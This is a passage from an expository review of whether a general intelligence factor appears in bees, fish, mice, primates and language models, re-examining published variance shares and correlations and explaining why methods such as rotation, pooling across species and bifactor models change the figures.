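It is unclear whether cleaner fish have a general factor. Aellen and colleagues (2022) tested 69 wild-caught females on three tasks and found three components of similar size, which accounted for 38.5, 32.8 and 28.7 percent of the variance. One task loaded negatively on the first component. Woodley of Menie and colleagues reanalysed the data by averaging each fish's ranks across the tasks and correlating each task with that average. All the correlations were positive, and they interpreted the result as a possible general factor accounting for 29.9 percent of the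 variance, or 19.3 percent when they included a fourth task.

Unrelated tasks would have given higher figures, 33 percent for three tasks and 25 percent for four, because each task is part of the average and therefore correlates with it. The published loadings imply that the cleaner fish tasks correlated at about −0.05 on average in the three-task set and −0.08 in the four-task set. The reanalysis therefore supports Aellen and colleagues' original conclusion. Woodley of Menie and colleagues themselves advise caution because their factor accounts for less variance than a single task.

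Finke, Scheiner and colleagues (2023), in *Individual consistency in the learning abilities of honey bees*, trained honeybees on three tasks. In the first, a bee learned which of two colours came with sugar, and in the second it learned the reverse. In the third, two colours each came with sugar when shown alone but not when shown together. Other bees did the same tasks with smells. Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues (2024), in *Possible evidence for the Law of General Intelligence in honeybees (Apis mellifera)*, factor-analysed the results and found one factor in each group, which accounted for 47 percent of the variance with colours and 52 percent with smells. They compare these figures with Warne and Burningham's 46 percent for humans.

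The samples were effectively 29 bees for colours and 21 for smells. Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues' confidence intervals for the eigenvalues correspond to 34 to 59 percent of the variance for colours and 35 to 67 percent for smells. In both groups the three correlations are probably too strong to be due to chance alone, but the weakest (about 0.25 for colours and 0.28 for smells) could easily be zero in a larger sample.

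Three tasks are also too few to test whether a single factor is the right model. A one-factor model has three loadings to fit the three correlations between the tasks, so it can usually match them exactly. In the smell group, the first learning task has a loading of 0.997, so the "general" factor is practically identical to the score on that task. If the correlation between the other two tasks had been slightly lower, an exact fit would have needed a loading above 1, which is impossible.

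There is also direct evidence against a general factor in bees. *Evidence of cognitive spezialization in an insect* (2021) reports that bees good at simple visual learning were also good at harder visual learning, but that this proficiency did not carry over to another sense.

| Animals | Number tested | Tasks | Method | First-factor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mice, 2003 | 56 | 5 | Factor analysis | 38% |
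| Mice, 2018 | 98 | 4 | Common factor | 31% |
| Mice, 2018 | 32 | 4 | Principal component | 43% |
| Rats | 11 pooled results | Varied | Meta-analysis | 54.5% |
| Dogs, 2016 | 65 | 3 | Higher-order factor | 17% |
| Dogs, 2024 | 129 | 5 measures kept | Common factor | 30% |
| Pigeons, without reaction time | 22 | 3 (4 scores) | Principal component | 44–45% |
| Magpies, 2018 | 46 | 4 | Principal component | 65% |
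| Magpies, 2024 | 36 | 4 | Principal component | 41% |
| Pheasants | 111 | 4 | Principal component | 36% |
| Guppies | 80 | 3 | Mixed model | 57% |
| Cleaner fish | 69 | 3 | Principal component | 38.5%, with mixed signs |
| Honeybees, colours | 29 | 3 | Common factor | 47% |
| Honeybees, smells | 21 | 3 | Common factor | 52% |

The figure for rats comes from a meta-analysis that Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues cite. It is less certain than it looks, because the one sample of 22 rats in Woodley of Menie and colleagues' comparison of species gave 32 percent.

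### The dispute over the average correlation

Woodley of Menie and colleagues reject the inference from weak correlations to weak general intelligence. Random error in test scores lowers the correlation between any two tests, and the standard correction is

corrected correlation = observed correlation/√(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

If both tests had a reliability of 0.5, correcting for unreliability would raise an observed correlation of 0.185 to 0.37, close to the uncorrected human figure. This is a serious objection, but its strength depends on how reliable animal tests are, and human correlations would also rise after correction.

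They also recommend judging animals by the share of variance that a factor explains instead of by the correlations between tasks. They found an average share of 30 percent across twelve species, using mostly the studies that Poirier and colleagues had collected. But a factor is calculated from the correlations, so measurement error affects both. If seven tasks correlate with one another at 0.185, their first principal component explains 30 percent of the variance. The two groups are largely describing the same weak pattern, one with correlations and the other with shares of variance.

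The 30 percent figure also comes mainly from mice, which make up 1,144 of the 1,595 animals. It includes some species whose first factor was not clearly general. The figure for song sparrows is 38.5 percent, but Flaim and Blaisdell note that the studies of that species found two factors and that some tasks did not load on the first. The figure for satin bowerbirds is 27.5 percent, from a study that found three components.

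### Hunger, boldness and similar tasks

Even a well-measured correlation between tasks need not come from a general ability. Most animal tasks offer food, so a hungrier animal may try harder at all of them. A bold animal may approach every new apparatus sooner and so learn more from each trial. *Fast learning in free-foraging bumble bees is negatively correlated with lifetime resource* warns that problem-solving tasks may measure fear of novelty, motivation, persistence or strength. The dog battery is open to this objection because persistence in trying to get food out of the toy loaded most heavily on its problem-solving factor.

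Researchers have tried to rule these explanations out. Blackburn and colleagues recorded each magpie's body mass, how much time it spent foraging, how efficiently it foraged, and how long it took to approach the apparatus. None of these predicted performance on any task, which is evidence against hunger and boldness as explanations, although the samples were too small to detect modest effects. Finke and colleagues used only bees motivated to complete the tasks. This should reduce differences in motivation but can't remove them, and Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues accept that motivation or basic motor ability could have produced their factor.

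Van Horik and colleagues controlled for more variables than most researchers. They reared their pheasants together from the first day of life and tested them all at the same age, and neither sex nor body condition explained the differences in learning. All four tasks required the bird to associate a colour with food, so they interpret their factor as an ability for associative learning rather than general intelligence, and label it *a* instead of *g*. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* raises the possibility that associative learning matters more in animal test batteries in general, while people are more likely to solve tasks by working out a rule.

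Biological measurements could help identify the cause of the general factor. Wass and colleagues gave mice a drug that permanently blocks certain dopamine receptors in the brain, and measured how quickly new ones appeared. Three days later, mice with higher scores on the general factor had more new receptors, with a correlation of 0.57 in about 20 animals. There was no such relation after one day or after twelve. The result suggests that the factor may reflect something in the brain, but dopamine is involved in both motivation and learning, so it doesn't show which of them connects the tasks.

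In *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*, Rochais, Schradin and Pillay (2023) tested 143 wild mice in a South African semi-desert and followed them through the dry season. Mice that were better at solving problems and inhibiting a mistaken response survived longer, but a composite score for general intelligence did not account for survival. Scott-Phillips and Barton, anthropologists at Durham University, conclude more broadly that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction, and that finding it in a species does not justify claims about how that species' mind works or evolved.

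## General factors in primates, within and between species

In research on primates, "general factor" can mean a dimension along which individuals of one species differ, as in the human and animal studies described so far. It can also mean a dimension along which species differ, in which case each row of the data table is a species instead of an individual animal. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017), which reviews both kinds of study, uses g for the factor within a species and G for the factor between species.

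A general factor can exist within primate species without existing between them, and the reverse is also possible, but the two are easy to conflate. Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis (2014), in *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G*, for example, cite both kinds of study in a single list when they say that most research has confirmed a general factor in primates.

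### A factor between species and none within them

Suppose researchers give two tasks to four animals from each of three species. The scores are invented, and each cell shows the score on the first task, then the score on the second.

| Species | Animal 1 | Animal 2 | Animal 3 | Animal 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2 | 2, 6 | 6, 2 | 6, 6 | 4, 4 |
| B | 4, 4 | 4, 8 | 8, 4 | 8, 8 | 6, 6 |
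| C | 6, 6 | 6, 10 | 10, 6 | 10, 10 | 8, 8 |

The correlation between scores on the two tasks is exactly 0 within each species but 1 across the species averages, which rise together. If the researchers pool all twelve animals and ignore species, they get a correlation of 0.4, the usual correlation between human tests.

The pooled figure follows from a simple rule. If a fraction B of each task's variance lies between species, then

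pooled correlation = B × correlation between species averages + (1 − B) × correlation within species

Here B is 0.4, so the pooled correlation is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4. With ten tasks of this kind and enough animals, the first principal component would account for 10 percent of the variance within a species, 46 percent in the pooled table and 100 percent across the species averages. Burkart and colleagues mention this possibility and call it Simpson's paradox, in which an association between groups can be absent within each group.

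### Monkeys tested one by one

Few researchers have given a varied battery of tests to many primates of one species. Burkart and colleagues describe an early study from 1997, in which Herndon and colleagues tested 30 rhesus macaques on six measures of memory and learning. The first principal component accounted for 48 percent of the variance, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.38, close to the human level. But the monkeys ranged from young adults to over 29 years old, and scores on the component fell steadily with age, so some of the correlation probably comes from ageing, as it can in a human sample of mixed ages.

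In *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009) gave a broader battery of 11 tasks to 22 cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys. In one task, the monkey had to reach around a transparent barrier to get food. In another, called A-not-B, it saw food go behind one screen five times and then behind a different screen, and had to change where it reached. Other tasks involved telling quantities apart, remembering where food was and catching a swinging raisin.

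Banerjee and colleagues ranked the monkeys on each task and fitted a model in which each rank reflects a general ability plus something specific to the task. The loadings on the general factor ranged from 0.25 for the raisin task to 0.54 for A-not-B. The squared loadings average 0.13, and the loadings imply an average correlation between tasks of about 0.12, which is lower than the average of 0.185 that Poirier and colleagues found across animal studies.

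Banerjee and colleagues emphasise that every loading was positive, but their model can't produce a negative one, because it computes each loading as the square root of a share of variance. A simulation gives better evidence of a general factor. Leaving out ties, the estimated general scores correctly predicted which of two monkeys would do better on a task in 64.5 percent of pairs. Only 2.4 percent of 10,000 random datasets exceeded that rate. Tamarins probably have a general factor, but a weak one. Several of the tasks had low reliability, which would make the factor look weaker than it is.

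### Two verdicts on chimpanzees

Most of the evidence on chimpanzees comes from the Primate Cognition Test Battery, a set of 16 tasks that Herrmann and colleagues published in 2007. The physical tasks include tracking hidden food as cups change places, comparing quantities and choosing a tool, and the social tasks include following a person's gaze and understanding pointing. Herrmann and colleagues gave the battery to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged about two and a half. The children did no better than the chimpanzees on the physical tasks, but much better on the social ones.

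In 2010 Herrmann and colleagues analysed how individuals differed on 15 of the tasks and found no general factor in either species. The chimpanzees' scores fitted one factor for spatial tasks and another for a mixture of physical and social tasks. The children's scores fitted three factors: spatial, physical and social.

By contrast, Hopkins and colleagues found a general factor when they tested 99 chimpanzees on 13 of the tasks in *Chimpanzee intelligence is heritable* (2014). Burkart and colleagues report that the results held when 86 of the animals retook the tests two years later, and that genetic differences accounted for about 53 percent of the variation in general scores.

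The two samples were almost the same size, so the number of animals can't explain the disagreement. The tasks differed somewhat, as Hopkins and colleagues included tool use, which the 2010 analysis had left out, and dropped one task on quantities and two social ones. The statistical methods probably mattered more. Herrmann and colleagues used a confirmatory analysis, which requires deciding in advance which tasks belong together. Hopkins and colleagues derived the components from their data, which could support either conclusion. The first component looked general before a varimax rotation, but the general factor seemed to disappear afterwards.

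Rotation redistributes the variance among the extracted factors so that each one loads strongly on a few tests and weakly on the rest. This makes group factors easier to see but hides a general factor. Rotating three factors from the nine-test battery in the first section would give a verbal, a numerical and a spatial factor, even though a general factor accounts for 40 percent of the variance in every test. Finding several rotated factors is therefore poor evidence against a general factor.

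The children's results also cast doubt on the battery. Humans are the species in which g is best established, so a battery that doesn't detect g in children could easily miss it in chimpanzees. Two-year-olds may have a weaker general factor than older people. But in a commentary published with Burkart and colleagues' review, Woodley of Menie and colleagues point out that the children's scores varied less than the chimpanzees' on every task, probably because the tasks were too easy for them. When nearly everyone passes a task, scores on it can't correlate strongly with scores on other tasks.

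The general factor that Hopkins and colleagues found was not strong by human standards either. Its loadings ranged from 0.05 to 0.61, so it can't have accounted for more than 34 percent of the variance. It passed parallel analysis, so it must have accounted for more than about 13 percent, the share that the first component would explain in random data for 99 animals and 13 tasks.

Differences in upbringing may also explain weak correlations between tasks in apes. Burkart and colleagues argue that an ape may learn one skill, such as using sticks as tools, so thoroughly that it becomes automatic. Two equally able apes with different histories would then excel at different tasks, which would lower the correlations. Imprecise measurement would also lower them. *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* notes that for most animal tasks nobody knows whether a low correlation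 means separate abilities or noisy scores.

### Seven species in one analysis

In *A Modular Mind?*, Amici, Barney and colleagues (2012) examined variation within and between species together, using scores from 99 animals of seven species: chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas, orangutans, spider monkeys, capuchins and long-tailed macaques. The 17 tasks covered inhibition (holding back an impulsive response), memory, following hidden food as cups swapped places, and choosing the cloth or string connected to food.

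In Amici and colleagues' preferred model, 66 percent of the variance was error, 17 percent came from some species doing better than others overall, and 17 percent came from species doing particularly well or badly in one kind of task. Spider monkeys, for example, did best with the cloths and strings, and orangutans did best at inhibition. The great apes did not consistently outperform the monkeys. Amici and colleagues call the overall species effect "G" and compare it with the general factor in humans, but it describes differences between species rather than between individuals.

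A fuller version of their model adds differences between individuals, and its results resemble the invented example. In this model, two tasks of different kinds share only the species' overall level (15 percent of the variance) and the individual's overall level (1 percent). Scores on the two tasks would therefore correlate at about 0.16 across all the animals, almost entirely because of differences between species.

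This doesn't show that individual primates lack a general factor. Nine of the 17 tasks gave each animal three trials or fewer, so individual scores were very noisy, and the sample included only five bonobos and eight gorillas. When Amici and colleagues used species averages instead, which cancel much of the noise, the overall species effect rose from 17 to 24 percent and the effect specific to one kind of task rose from 17 to 32 percent. Some apparent species differences may also be differences between experimenters, because one person tested all three monkey species and four of the six experimenters gave only one kind of task.

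Other comparisons of several species have also found more than one dimension. In *The Evolution of Cognitive Control in Lemurs*, four tasks produced two components, which accounted for 38.5 and 29.7 percent of the variance. The A-not-B task, which had the highest general loading in tamarins, loaded on its own component. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* tested baboons and macaques and compared their results with those of apes. Amici and colleagues reported that a general factor could not explain the differences they found between species.

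Burkart and colleagues suggest that mixed studies find less of a general factor because their species are so similar in overall ability that particular strengths and weaknesses obscure the general difference. Amici and colleagues doubt this and think a more uniform set of species could equally have made a general factor easier to find. The pooled-correlation rule supports Burkart and colleagues, because correlations between tasks must fall if species differ less in overall ability but just as much in their particular strengths and weaknesses.

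### Where the 47 percent comes from

The most quoted primate figure comes from Reader, Hager and Laland's *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence* (2011), which used published reports of behaviour instead of testing animals. They searched more than 4,000 articles, published over 75 years, for reports of primates inventing new behaviour, learning from others, using tools, and extracting hidden food such as nuts or buried roots. They took reports of a fifth behaviour, tactical deception, from an existing collection. A species' score on each measure was the number of reports, adjusted for how much researchers had studied that species.

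Across 62 species, all ten correlations between the five measures were positive, ranging from 0.51 to 0.74. The first principal component accounted for 65 percent of the variance.

The 47 percent comes from another analysis, which covered 44 species and added three ecological variables (dietary variety, the proportion of fruit in the diet, and social group size). These variables are not measures of cognitive performance, and two of them hardly load on the first component (0.13 for fruit and −0.05 for group size). Adding them raised the total variance from 5 to 8 but the first eigenvalue only from about 3.3 to 3.8. The first component's share therefore fell from 65 to 47 percent, which happens to be close to the human figure. The share would have fallen to about 41 percent if the three added variables had been unrelated to the five behaviours.

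| Measures | Rows in the table | First component | Corrected for shared ancestry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five behaviours | 62 species | 65% | 53% |
| Five behaviours and three ecological variables | 44 species | 47% | 38% |
| Five behaviours | Genera | 75% | Not reported |

The last row groups related species into genera. This averages out errors in the scores of little-studied species, and the share rises by ten percentage points. Grouping species more coarsely can therefore strengthen the factor even though the animals are the same.

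### Shared ancestry and unequal attention

Two closely related species may both use tools and learn from others because they inherited these abilities from the same ancestor, so counting them separately would count one evolutionary event twice. Reader and colleagues corrected for this with independent contrasts, a method that analyses the differences between neighbouring branches of the family tree instead of the species' own scores. They still found a general component, but it explained 53 percent of the variance instead of 65. In the analysis with ecological variables, its share fell from 47 to 38 percent, and deception loaded partly on a second component along with group size.

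Unequal research effort is a bigger worry, because scientists will report more of every behaviour in the species they watch more closely. Reader and colleagues adjusted each score for the number of publications about the species, tried several other measures of effort, and repeated the analysis without the great apes, because observers might be more willing to call their behaviour clever. The results were similar each time. However, *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* reports that 96 percent of recorded tool use in primates comes from three groups: chimpanzees and bonobos, orangutans, and capuchins. These groups still score far higher than the rest after correction for research effort.

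*General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* (Shuker, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), the commentary that Scott-Phillips and Barton co-wrote, raises a related objection. Observers of large groups see more animals per hour, and so may record more of every behaviour. This would create correlations between the measures even if the underlying abilities were unrelated. But if this were the main explanation, group size should correlate with all five measures. In Reader and colleagues' data, group size correlates at 0.30 with deception but at no more than 0.12 with any of the others. Shuker and colleagues also note that some habitats make animals easier to see, and the group-size correlations can't rule out that explanation.

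Their other objections concern what the factor means. Leaf-eating primates tend to live in smaller groups, range less widely, extract less hidden food and use fewer tools than primates with mixed diets. Several separate abilities could therefore evolve together because they suit the same way of life. Good depth vision and skilful hands, which are not general intelligence, would also help with many of the recorded behaviours.

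Reader and colleagues have some evidence that their factor measures more than reporting habits or ways of life. Species that score high on it also tend to do well in laboratory tests of learning. The factor accounts for 36 percent of the variation in test performance among 18 groups of primates, or 23 percent after correction for ancestry. But Reader and colleagues urge caution in linking it to human g, since the correlations arise across species rather than within one.

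### The 85 percent from laboratory experiments

Laboratory experiments avoid the unevenness of field reports. In 2006 Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson combined published results for 24 groups of primates, mostly genera, on nine kinds of experiment, including tool use, detours around obstacles and reversal learning (adapting when the rewarded choice changes). They found a strong general factor, on which great apes scored highest.

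Amici and colleagues say that this factor accounted for about 85 percent of the variance, but Banerjee and colleagues describe the same number as a rate of correct predictions. For 85 percent of pairs, the factor correctly predicted which group would do better on a given task. Guessing would be right half the time, so a rate of this kind starts at 50 percent instead of zero. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the two scales are related by

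proportion of pairs predicted correctly = 1/2 + arcsin(loading)/π

A rate of 85 percent therefore corresponds to a loading of 0.89, or 79 percent of the variance. The mislabelling makes little difference here, but it would matter for a weak factor. In tamarins, the 64.5 percent of pairs predicted correctly corresponds to only 19 percent of the variance. These converted figures are still somewhat too high, because the researchers estimated the general scores from the same results they then predicted. For the tamarins, the model's own loadings give 13 percent.

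The experiments also have weaknesses. Deaner and colleagues had to combine results from different laboratories, and some groups had taken far fewer tests than others. Amici and colleagues add that the battery had few tests of inhibition but included tool use and learning to tell objects apart, at which great apes are known to excel. Still, laboratory results and field reports both point to a strong general factor between species, while the evidence for one within species is much weaker.

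### Whether a language model is an individual or a species

The 47 percent from Reader and colleagues is not a primate version of human g, because it describes differences between species rather than individuals, uses counts of published reports instead of test scores, and depends on how many ecological variables the analysis includes. Using the 65 percent instead would not help. Burkart and colleagues point out that the share rises with the variety of the subjects, so a sample that includes both lemurs and great apes will give a higher figure than a sample from a single genus. They also warn against using the share to measure how much general intelligence a species has. A closer human equivalent to these comparisons between species would be a table of averages for very different groups of people.

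The distinction between within-species and between-species comparisons matters for language models because it isn't obvious which kind applies to them. A benchmark table has one row per model, just as the data from a human study have one row per person, but models can differ in size, design and training much more than members of one species usually differ in their brains and upbringing. In this respect a varied set of models is more like a set of species, and separate copies of one model are more like individuals of the same species. Models built from a common predecessor also raise the problem of shared ancestry.

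If language models are more like species than like individuals, a first-factor share well above the human 46 percent is less surprising. Comparisons between primate species can produce a share that high even where individual animals show only a weak general factor. A closer parallel to human studies, which compare people of the same age, would require models of similar size and generation.

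## The figures reported for language models

Published estimates of the first factor's share of total variance in language models range from about 66 to 90 percent. The studies used different methods on batteries of 5 to 163 tests, and their results agree more closely than those percentages suggest.

### 85 percent in 2023

The earliest of the high figures comes from *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023), which used the scores of all 1,232 models then on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. The battery began with 60 tests, 57 of them exams from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering subjects from virology to world religions. Most questions had four possible answers, so a model that guesses will score about 25 percent. Ilić dropped every test on which more than a fifth of the models scored below 26 percent. That left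 23 tests, 20 of them from MMLU. (Ilić reports 22 in the text but publishes loadings for 23.)

The average correlation between tests was 0.84, and a single common factor accounted for 85.4 percent of the total variance. Parallel analysis supported keeping a second factor, but Ilić rejected it because it correlated at 0.8 with the first and raised the variance explained only to 87 percent. The second factor was the main factor for just one test, TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. TruthfulQA also had the lowest loading on the general factor, at 0.57, so the general factor accounted for only about a third of the variance in TruthfulQA scores.

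Ilić then analysed 88 models from the leaderboard of GLUE, an older set of language tasks, and again found an average correlation of 0.84 and a factor that accounted for 85 percent of the variance. This replication is weaker than it looks because five of the ten GLUE tests measure much the same ability, judging whether one piece of text follows from another, and two of those five are versions of a single benchmark.

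The samples were also less varied than their size suggests. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) point out that most models on the Open LLM Leaderboard are adaptations of a small set of base models. Both of Ilić's results are also out of date, since they describe models from 2023 or earlier.

### Twelve tests and 591 models

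*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reports the best-known figure, 66 percent. Ilić and Gignac selected 591 of 3,862 models for the main analysis and used two other subsamples as a check. The models belong to an earlier generation. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, they answered 18 percent correctly on average, and half of them scored below 9 percent.

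Ilić and Gignac chose twelve tests to match a standard theory of human abilities, with three each for reasoning, specialised knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematical knowledge. But nine consisted of MMLU questions. The other three were GSM8K, HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a passage) and Winogrande (working out which of two things a sentence refers to). Three of the nine MMLU tests took at least some of their questions from the same elementary mathematics exam.

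Before the analysis, they also removed questions from some tests if the item-total correlation was zero or negative. This correlation shows whether the models that answered a question correctly also tended to do well on the rest of the test. Developers of human tests often remove such questions too, but doing so makes each test more consistent and so tends to raise its correlations with other tests.

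The cuts may have removed most of the questions from some tests. The two history tests had 44 and 48 questions, while the MMLU exams they came from have 164 and 204, according to Krumdick and colleagues' list. One maths test had 53 questions from three exams with 429 in total. Ilić and Gignac may have left out some of the missing questions for other reasons. The three knowledge tests kept nearly all their questions.

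All 66 correlations between the tests were positive, with an average of 0.73. The three knowledge tests correlated with one another at 0.98 to 0.99, so they measured almost the same thing. The lowest correlation, 0.35, was between two short tests built from the elementary mathematics exam, probably in part because short tests measure less precisely.

### The planned model and its replacement

Ilić and Gignac had planned a hierarchical model, with a general factor above four group factors, one for each kind of ability. The model failed on these data because, for two of the group factors, the estimated variance left over after accounting for the general factor was negative, and a variance can't be less than zero.

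They then explored the data without a fixed plan. Parallel analysis kept one factor, but a one-factor model fitted poorly. It scored 0.814 on the Tucker–Lewis index, a measure of fit on which they required at least 0.95. A two-factor model scored 0.870, and its factors correlated at 0.78.

They finally chose a bifactor model in which all twelve tests loaded on a general factor and the six knowledge and reading tests also loaded on a single group factor. This model still needed three correlated residuals, which let two tests share something that the factors don't explain. One was for HellaSwag and Winogrande, which correlated at 0.95, and another was for the two history tests, which correlated at 0.97. They added the third, for two of the maths tests, after seeing in the software's output that it would improve the fit. The model scored 0.977 on the Tucker–Lewis index and met two of their three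 other criteria.

The twelve tests' loadings on the general factor ranged from 0.64 to 0.96 and averaged 0.81. Their squares add up to 7.87, and dividing by twelve gives the published figure of 65.6 percent of the total variance. Loadings on the group factor averaged 0.50 across its six tests, so it accounted for at least another 12 percent. Ilić and Gignac chose this factor model after seeing how others fitted the same data, so the split between general and group variance needs to be confirmed on other language models.

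The paper also reports an omega hierarchical of 0.94 for the summed score, which is higher than its other published figures support. The twelve loadings average 0.81 and add up to 9.7, so the general factor contributes 9.7², or about 94, to the variance of the sum. The average correlation between the scores is 0.73, so the total variance is 12 + 132 × 0.73, or about 108. Dividing 94 by 108 gives an omega of 0.87. An omega of 0.94 would require an average loading of about 0.84.

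### The same data by other methods

The equal-correlation formula shows how much the choice of method matters here. For twelve tests with an average correlation of 0.73, the first principal component's share should be

0.73 + (1 − 0.73)/12 = 0.75

or 75 percent. The real correlations are unequal, and a principal component analysis of the published table gives slightly more, 76 percent. A single common factor with no group factor or correlated residuals would account for about 74 percent.

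The figure for the same 591 models can be 66, 74 or 76 percent. Most of the difference comes from the group factor and the correlated residuals, which account for variance that would otherwise be assigned to a single factor. The apparent rise from 66 percent in 2024 to between 75 and 79 percent in two of the 2026 studies is therefore not evidence that the general factor has become stronger.

The tests in Ilić's 2023 study, which found 85 percent, correlated more strongly than those in the 2024 data, at 0.84 compared with 0.73. A difference in method doesn't explain the higher figure, because a single common factor gives only 74 percent for the 2024 data.

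### Ten benchmarks and 156 models

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, March 2026) includes a newer factor analysis. Most of the paper is about new tests adapted from neuropsychology, and the factor analysis examines what existing benchmarks have in common. It covers 156 models and ten well-known benchmarks, each with scores for more than 100 models. The scores come from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs models on standard benchmarks and publishes the results.

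Parallel analysis retained one factor. This factor, extracted by principal axis factoring (the form of common factor analysis that Ilić had used), accounted for 75 percent of the total variance. The last column of the table below shows the square of each loading.

| Benchmark | Content | Loading | Variance due to the general factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 0.943 | 89% |
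| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 0.926 | 86% |
| SciCode | Programming for scientific research | 0.922 | 85% |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 0.875 | 77% |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 0.870 | 76% |
| IFBench | Following precise instructions | 0.861 | 74% |
| Terminal-Bench | Tasks on a computer's command line | 0.834 | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions in many subjects | 0.825 | 68% |
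| τ-Bench | Helping a user through conversation and software tools | 0.818 | 67% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard questions from many fields | 0.768 | 59% |

The lowest of these loadings is higher than the highest in the WISC-IV sample of American children, which was 0.72. The battery is more varied than the ones from 2023 and 2024 because it includes programming, long documents and multi-step tasks as well as exam questions. However, all ten benchmarks use text, and none requires a model to interpret images.

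Multiplying these loadings gives a predicted correlation of 0.87 between GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, and 0.63 between τ-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The average over all 45 pairs is about 0.75, and the first principal component would account for about 77 percent of the variance.

The 75 percent is best compared with the 74 percent that a single common factor gives for Ilić and Gignac's data, not with their 65.6 percent, because Haznitrama and colleagues did not separate out group factors. They had no group factors to separate because parallel analysis kept only one factor. Parallel analysis also kept only one factor in the 2024 study, yet a one-factor model fitted those data poorly. These ten benchmarks could therefore also contain smaller clusters, and a model that included them would probably give the general factor a smaller share.

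Haznitrama and colleagues treat the result mainly as a criticism of the benchmarks. If ten tests with different names mostly rank models in the same order, running all ten adds less information than it seems to.

### Three other results from 2026

Zhu found that the first principal component accounted for 79.4 percent of the variance in Artificial Analysis scores captured in July 2026. This figure is not fully independent of the 75 percent above, because both analyses used scores from Artificial Analysis and many of the benchmarks are the same or newer versions. Zhu added GDPval, which imitates paid professional work, and another test of multi-step tasks. Only 96 of the 548 model configurations on the leaderboard had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Haznitrama and colleagues' result is 77 percent when converted to a principal component, which is close to Zhu's.

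Krumdick and colleagues collected their own data instead of relying on a leaderboard. They tested 65 models on 163 tasks from 27 benchmarks, including chemistry, finance, reading comprehension and logic puzzles. The first principal component accounted for almost 70 percent of the variance, and up to three components passed parallel analysis. They left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so their sample is less informative about the newest systems.

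With 163 tasks, the equal-correlation formula gives a first component whose share of the variance is almost equal to the average correlation, so the average correlation must be close to 0.7. Twelve tests with the same average would give a first component of about 72 percent. The widest battery in these studies therefore gives a somewhat lower figure than the others, but one still far above the human figure.

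*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports the highest share of variance, 90 percent. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks from technical reports and outside evaluations, but more than half of the scores were missing. The main analysis used five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school maths, competition maths, programming and graduate-level science. Only 19 models had scores on all five. The first principal component had an eigenvalue of 4.50 out of 5, which gives the 90 percent figure.

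The small number of tests explains little of the 90 percent share. Five tests need an average correlation of about 0.87 to reach that share, and twelve tests with the same average would still give 88 or 89 percent. The small sample is a bigger problem, and Krakauer calls the conclusions provisional for that reason. The models also ranged from Llama 2, released in 2023, to much stronger reasoning models, and such a wide range of ability tends to raise every correlation.

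### Figures that measure something else

Some published percentages can't be compared directly. Kearns reports that in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, a 2023 study by Ryan Burnell and colleagues, the largest factor accounted for 33 percent of the common variance. Burnell and colleagues divided that variance among three correlated factors, and the 33 percent belongs only to the comprehension factor, so it doesn't mean that the general factor was weaker than in humans.

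The average correlation, which Kearns gives as 0.56, is a better guide to their result. Zhu describes the data as covering 29 models and 27 tasks. If every pair of the 27 tasks had that average correlation, the first principal component would explain about 58 percent of the variance. This is the lowest estimate for language models in these studies, but it is still higher than the human one.

Kearns analysed the Open LLM Leaderboard and, according to Zhu's summary, found a factor that accounted for 72 percent of the common variance. The average correlation in Kearns's data was 0.64. The 75 percent in Haznitrama and colleagues' study is a share of total variance, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

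*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, reports that the first principal component explains 95.25 percent of the variance in a table with 23 rows and 10 columns, an even higher figure than Krakauer's. The audit covered ten models, so the columns are probably models and the rows tasks, the reverse of the usual arrangement. If so, the component mostly shows that the same tasks were hard for all ten models. That could happen even if the models were equally capable, so the component wouldn't be a general factor in the sense used for humans.

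The number of factors also varies between studies, partly because researchers use different rules for deciding how many to keep. Zhu mentions a 2026 study by Aviya Maimon and colleagues that used a more lenient rule than parallel analysis and kept eight factors from the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes one large component and a second of borderline significance. Models that score high on the second component do well at tasks that require acting over many steps, but worse at vision and mathematics.

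### One scale for all the studies

The average correlation puts most of these results on the same scale, as it did for the animal studies. An asterisk marks averages calculated from the published shares or loadings. The rows from 2023 and 2024 describe earlier generations of models.

| Study | Date | Models | Tests | Method | Reported share | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić, Open LLM Leaderboard | 2023 | 1,232 | 23 | One common factor | 85.4% | 0.84 |
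| Ilić, GLUE | 2023 | 88 | 10 | One common factor | 85% | 0.84 |
| Burnell and colleagues | 2023 | 29 | 27 | Three correlated factors | None for a general factor | 0.56 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 2024 | 591 | 12 | Bifactor model | 65.6% | 0.73 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | March 2026 | 156 | 10 | One common factor | 75% | 0.75* |
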